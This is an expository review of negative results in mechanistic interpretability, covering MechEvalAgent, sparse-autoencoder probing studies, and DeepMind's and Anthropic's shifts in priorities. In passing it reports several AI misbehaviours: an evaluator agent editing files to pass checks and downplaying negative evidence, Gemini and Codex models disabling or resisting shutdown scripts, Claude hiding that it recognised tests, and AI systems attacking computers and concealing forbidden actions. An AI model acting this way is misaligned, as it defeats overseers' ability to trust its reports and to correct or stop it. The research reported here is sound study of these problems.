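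Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. AI agents repeated published research in ten of them and explored open questions in another ten, and human researchers did the last ten. One person also reviewed each study using the same checklists. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of the checks, while versions that couldn't run the code agreed on only about 45%.

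More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check. Many failures came from missing packages or code that crashed, which doesn't show that the explanations were wrong, but others were more serious. One AI agent, repeating the work on indirect objects, concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another study, removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

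In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this, and sometimes played down negative evidence. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated this behaviour. The three people who judged its work also co-wrote the paper, so an outside team might not accept all 51 extra problems.

Agents can produce negative results too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. An agent receives a circuit and must explain what each component does. The paper's own agent system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE uses that result when proposing the next one. Its logs therefore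 list failed explanations, which researchers could publish with almost no extra work.

The list's value would depend on the quality of the tests. The best of the four language models tested chose the right label, out of five, for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The models mostly started from reasonable hypotheses, but later produced incomplete test plans, wrote code that crashed or left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models may do better, but a log entry should still show that the code ran.

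Khan and colleagues left the indirect object task out of their benchmark because agents might recite the published answer. A public catalogue would create the same problem for failures. An agent that had read about the kisses and necklaces could report them without running an experiment, so anyone testing whether agents can find counterexamples would need to keep some cases private.

As a further safeguard, Trattner recommends in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (2026) that researchers keep a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI influenced. For a failed circuit, the record would show whether a person or an agent chose the metric and the prompts, and when.

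### AI systems as readers

Lee argues that language models make it more worthwhile to record failures. People used to ignore most failures because finding a relevant one could take more effort than repeating the experiment. A language model can search thousands of records in seconds. *Attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* describes a small example. A researcher had Claude run a series of unsuccessful experiments before reading two earlier posts that had found little benefit from filler tokens. The new experiments also involved extra training, so they didn't just repeat the earlier work, but searching first might have improved their design.

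Lee's other argument is that models trained mostly on successes will expect experiments to succeed too often. Chauhan develops this into a measure called the *null result gap*,

$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{reported as a success})-\Pr(\text{holds up}),$$

where both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. If 92% of published psychology hypotheses appear as successes and 36% replicate, the gap is 0.56. An AI system that searches the literature, summarises it and judges the summary could make the distortion worse at each step. Chauhan multiplies assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 to get a total of about 2.18.

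The direction is plausible, but the size is a guess, because Chauhan chose the factors by analogy with other studies and didn't measure them in a working system. Applying them to psychology gives $0.56\times2.18\approx1.22$, which is too large to be a difference between two probabilities, so Chauhan calls the result an index. The replication rate is also an imperfect measure of truth, because a replication can miss a real effect.

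Lee proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask how likely each was to succeed. Some models would also receive records of related successes, failures or both. Lee predicts that records of successes alone will make the forecasts worse, and that records of failures will help most when they include the cause. Nobody had run the experiment when the paper appeared. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* offer a hint, since the entrants' confidence scores were too high for claims that later failed to replicate. Missing negative results could be one reason, though not the only one.

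Interpretability researchers could run a version that needs fewer resources. They could ask several agents to plan a study of the indirect object circuit, give only half of them the failure records, and count how many in each group plan to test the model's mistakes.

### Time, blame and floods

Someone has to check the records. In Bai and colleagues' study, people needed 2.2 hours per review on average, and more than three for many human-written projects. A full replication takes longer, 10 to 25 hours by zroe1's estimate. At that rate, 100 papers would take 1,000 to 2,500 hours, or roughly six to seventeen months of one person's working time. Replication is practical for the claims that many others depend on, but not for every circuit.

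Authors also bear a burden when their work is criticized. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* asks whether someone with 50 papers should have to answer every criticism of them for years. A wrong accusation could do real harm, and zroe1 declined to name a paper that seemed mostly false, even when readers asked.

Two attempts to replicate the same study show how a catalogue could mislabel a negative result. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, xplorer1 tried this with a method that saves memory by storing the model at lower precision, and the harmful advice didn't appear. Tennant, Timm and colleagues did reproduce the effect in *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*. If a catalogue had marked the original paper "failed to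 replicate" after the first attempt, the label would have been unfair. "Not found with low-precision training on this model" would have been accurate, and more useful to anyone planning a third attempt. A catalogue should describe the claim and the test, never the authors, and should give them time to reply before an entry appears.

Too many poor entries may be the most serious risk. Lee warns that large numbers of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them, and would publish a methodological mistake only if others are likely to repeat it. By Lee's figures, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, already rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and AI agents can add many more. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers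 found integrity defects in 114, and none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set.

Counterexamples are much easier to check than explanations. A server can confirm that a circuit and its model output different names on a given prompt by loading the weights and running both. Before anyone reviews an entry, a catalogue could run this check automatically and reject the entry if the failure doesn't appear. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the prompt is within the claim's scope. They also can't easily verify how many prompts the submitter tried, so checking a claimed failure rate would require a fresh random sample.

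## Have negative results changed what interpretability researchers do?

In psychology, failed replications have barely reduced citations of the original studies, so published failures might not change what interpretability researchers do either. Sparse autoencoders are a good test case because several groups published negative results about them within a few months, and one leading team then announced a change of plan.

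Researchers already knew that autoencoders could produce well-scoring features from random networks and that absorption could leave gaps in a feature. Those problems concern whether features match their labels. In early 2025, researchers turned to the more practical question of whether autoencoders help with tasks that people would want to do anyway.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on their attempt to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. To make the task harder, they included *jailbreaks*, which are text meant to stop a model from refusing, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them mainly on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were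 not in the training data.

The team compared two kinds of classifier on a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. One was an ordinary linear probe, which scores all 3,584 numbers in an activation $x$. The other was a sparse probe, which scores only a small set $S$ of the autoencoder's features:

$$s_{\text{linear}}(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{3584}w_jx_j,\qquad s_{\text{sparse}}(x)=b+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,f_i(x),$$

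where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do so.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks |
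|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Sparse probe, one feature | Can't fit even the training prompts | – |
| Sparse probe, about 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Sparse probe, autoencoder retrained on chat data | Good | Closes about half the gap |

Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended, or it may do so and the autoencoder may have missed the concept. They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the information needed for the task.

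The autoencoder's features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the classifiers. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets and done worse.

### Stronger baselines, weaker results

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, focusing on difficult conditions where they thought autoencoders should have an advantage: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The simpler baselines included logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and nearest-neighbour classification.

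With so many datasets, a probe built on an autoencoder will sometimes beat the baselines, but that helps only if researchers can tell in advance when it will happen. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method for each dataset by its performance on held-out examples, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results. They found no way of adding them that consistently did better than the baselines alone.

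Autoencoders at first seemed to help with other tasks, including finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines achieved similar results. This weakens the one positive result from DeepMind's study, because the team might have found the formatting differences without an autoencoder.

A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier post by the same researchers. Promising results had repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. If they had stopped at the first baseline, they would have added a positive result to the literature, as with machine learning for fluid equations.

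The two studies aren't independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied heavily on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The studies are therefore better evidence about autoencoders for Gemma 2 than about autoencoders in general.

### Why DeepMind changed its plans

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though they didn't think they were useless. The team turned to other work, including comparing related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

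The harmful-intent study alone was not enough to cause this change. Smith and colleagues called its results disheartening but also pointed to similar failures in other work. Eoin Farrell and colleagues had found that removing dangerous knowledge with autoencoder features caused more side effects than an existing method. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues had compared ways of steering models in a benchmark called AxBench, where prompting did best and autoencoders weren't competitive. Smith and colleagues were also troubled by how few successes there were, arguing that if autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler tools.

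The DeepMind team had no catalogue to consult. The closest thing was a list of known problems in the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which the team's post refers readers to. The rest of the evidence came from the team's own experience and from separate papers, each with its own task and baselines. AxBench did supply a structured comparison, and other researchers turned Farrell's experiment into a standard test in SAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders. But combining all this into a decision took experts who already knew the literature.

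The team described the informal post as a set of snippets that weren't a good fit for a paper. It still became the field's best-known negative result, probably because a prominent team had acted on it.

### Did the experiment test autoencoders?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. That idea could be false, so even a perfect autoencoder, which would split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better.

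A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed its plans because of many results. The team member added that the size of the gap was still evidence against autoencoders, because a tool that had found the right concepts should have performed nearly as well as the linear probe.

Marks's objection applies to the sparse probes but not to the probe on reconstructed activations. That probe could use every dimension and still did worse, so at least part of the failure came from the autoencoder. How much is unclear, because Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept or the model had never represented it in a simple form.

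Marks also argued that some of the failures should count against interpretability as a whole. If a method solves a task without requiring anyone to understand the model, the task needs interpretability less than researchers had thought. Marks counts a linear probe used only as a classifier as such a method, because nobody has to know what its direction means. A catalogue that filed the result under "sparse autoencoders" would record the DeepMind team's interpretation of the failure along with the failure.

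### What happened to autoencoders afterwards

Researchers kept using them, often for more modest purposes. The reply to Marks described most of their interesting applications as discovery and generating hypotheses. Another comment compared them to clustering, which groups data usefully without revealing the "true" groups. The comment added that it was still unclear whether they suggested better hypotheses than simpler methods, such as reading a model's outputs.

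Marks saw a further use. If a classifier that predicts people's occupations has learned to rely on gender, and no available data separate the two, a researcher could look through the classifier's features and remove those related to gender. Marks and colleagues had demonstrated this on short biographies. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so that task was easier than it had seemed, but Marks still thought the approach could help with harder cases.

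Some researchers worked on the known defects. Smith and colleagues had praised Matryoshka autoencoders for reducing absorption, and recommended that future work start from a specific problem and verify that a change fixes it. Korznikov and colleagues say they ran their tests with random directions because of the growing number of negative results. Google DeepMind had given autoencoder research less priority but did not abandon it, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

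Anthropic also continued to use learned features. Its *Circuits Updates* for November 2025 describes 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers traced the drop to attention heads that stopped attending to the right answer. Suppressing one feature related to refusal brought accuracy back to 93%.

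This experiment gave the researchers a specific mechanism to test, which is the kind of discovery defenders of these tools had in mind. It doesn't show that a learned feature was necessary, because a direction calculated from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts might also have restored accuracy. In June 2026, Anthropic still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and reported on a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

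Subhash Kantamneni, who co-led the study of 113 datasets, later helped develop a different approach at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two copies are trained together, and better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

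During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used this tool to find cases where Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents equipped with the tool did better than the baselines. The 2025 studies had called for this kind of comparison and share a researcher with this work, but that doesn't prove they led to it.

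### An older counterexample that changed the field

Sparse autoencoders themselves became popular partly because of a counterexample. Early circuit researchers hoped to explain networks neuron by neuron, but they found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns. If this is right, a neuron's various responses reveal little about how the network works, and researchers first have to separate the overlapping concepts. Sparse autoencoders offered a way to do this.

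In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had worked on InceptionV1 and once accepted the standard explanation for the confusing neurons in its later layers, but now attributes them to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been interpretable. In networks with the same size and training data but ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

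The following month, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and predicted. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Other groups still need to test it, because Cammarata is a co-author of this paper and both works come from the company Goodfire.

If Cammarata is right, the cat-and-car neuron was still a valid counterexample to the claim that every neuron represents one simple concept, but the explanation for it was wrong and influenced years of research. A few memorable cases had a large effect on the field, though nobody had systematically recorded how common such neurons were in different networks. Such a record might have shown earlier that they became rarer as network designs improved.

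### What researchers built on positive claims

Positive claims about circuits have influenced research differently, because other researchers build on them. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become better at using earlier parts of a text. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey, on features, circuits and how models learn.

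Arthur Conmy and colleagues relied on published circuits to develop and test ACDC, the automatic search that appears in several of the studies described earlier. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they checked whether ACDC could recover circuits that people had found by hand, including the one for indirect objects. For the greater-than task, it selected 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had described.

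This use doesn't require the original circuit to be complete, but an incomplete circuit is a poor standard for scoring search methods, because a method that found the missing parts would score lower for finding them. If the roughly 88 head outputs in Zhang and colleagues' extended version were scored against the original circuit for indirect objects, at most 26, or 30%, would count as correct.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, largely avoids this problem. Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. In its first part, a method proposes circuits of different sizes. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections, with 1 for a perfect match, one of the scores is

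$$\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

Lower scores are better. For example, if three equally weighted sizes have a faithfulness of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1, the score is roughly $(0.4+0.1+0.1)/3=0.2$. The score penalizes a circuit for exaggerating the model's preference just as it does for weakening it. But $f$ is still an average over prompts, so the docstring circuit would receive almost no penalty because its errors largely cancel out.

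The second part of MIB tests whether methods can locate a particular variable inside a model. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. This negative result came from a structured comparison on shared tasks, and anyone with a better autoencoder can submit it to the same test. But the result appeared in April 2025, after DeepMind's team had announced its decision.

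Counterexamples also depend on positive claims. GPT-2 small's prediction that Courtney gave a bone to Courtney is evidence about a mechanism only because researchers had proposed the 26-head circuit. Otherwise, it would be an ordinary mistake by a small language model. Similarly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could find their worst cases only because three circuits had already been published.

### Is usefulness a better test?

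By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was proposing, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, to judge research by whether it helps with a *proxy task*, a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features. It concluded that it had learned little from scores on this objective and much more from trying to use the autoencoders. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda, who leads the team, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

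The essay's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an unexpectedly low misbehaviour rate of 0% on a set of tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers calculated a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

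The result was useful even though the researchers understood little of the mechanism. But Google DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened. Ruling it out requires the same kind of controls as a claim about a mechanism.

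The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. This finding limits how far the explanation for Gemini can be generalised, though it doesn't refute it. Readers would have to find Palisade's result in another footnote.

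A proxy task can also stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The essay tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but gives no general rule for deciding when a proxy has failed, who should check or how often. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

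Researchers who choose a proxy task are in effect claiming that methods that do well on it will also help with the goal. A method that does well on the task but badly on the goal is a counterexample to that claim. Researchers who take the pragmatic approach therefore still need counterexamples, but to claims about tasks instead of claims about circuits.

Other critics worry about what such tests reward. According to a 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, interpretability research requires the extra work of studying a model's internals but has to compete with methods that don't. Only projects that win this comparison survive, whether or not they produce understanding. The post argues that natural language autoencoders fall short because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues'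 independent checks answer this for the cases they examined, but not for every description the tool might produce.

In a comment on the DeepMind essay, Richard Ngo objected that researchers can rarely predict what a major discovery will be good for, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity. It also accepts predictions as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Looking for counterexamples to an explanation would then count as a proxy task if the explanation matters for safety. The team would probably not count most work on GPT-2 small, which it considers too different from current models.

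### An argument from the record of failures

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used past failures to argue against the whole programme of reverse engineering AI models. Their article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) appeared two months after DeepMind's negative results. It reviews a decade of techniques that attracted excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders.

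Two of their cases resemble the counterexamples in a catalogue. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used to answer multiple-choice questions. When the format of the questions changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance.

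Hendrycks and Hiscott think such failures are unsurprising. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, but people can hold only about a paragraph in mind. Any explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. They recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic work and instead studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called *representation engineering*.

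The indirect object circuit explains GPT-2 small's mistakes poorly, which supports the point about unusual cases. But researchers don't expect one paragraph to explain a whole model. An explanation of a single behaviour can be much shorter than the model's weights and still be accurate within a stated scope.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also don't count how many attempts were made in total. They chose prominent disappointments and concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". They would have to weigh these against the partial successes that Google DeepMind lists, such as finding that models plan ahead when writing and have internal signals for whether they recognise a name. Even these successes need careful interpretation. In one exercise, teams used autoencoders to discover a model's hidden goal, but Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline.

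The dispute is also narrower than the article's title suggests. Representation engineering works with a model's activations, and its tools are similar to the linear probes and steering directions that outperformed autoencoders. Hendrycks helped develop it, so the article promotes his own approach, though DeepMind's results also support it. Cammarata's essay is a more fundamental challenge because it proposes that individual neurons are much easier to understand than critics of the field assume. Understanding most neurons would still not explain how billions of them produce a particular answer.

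The article made an existing record of failures more visible to people outside the field. It can't have caused DeepMind's change of direction, which came first.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

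Part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to achieve, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now relies partly on such translations to monitor models in use, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey's first reasons concern what people now need from interpretability. One is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a worse guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

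Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has spent much of its recent effort helping them. Anthropic published detailed reports on several of these incidents. The reports record failures that changed a leading team's work, but these were failures in how models behaved, not in explanations of their internals.
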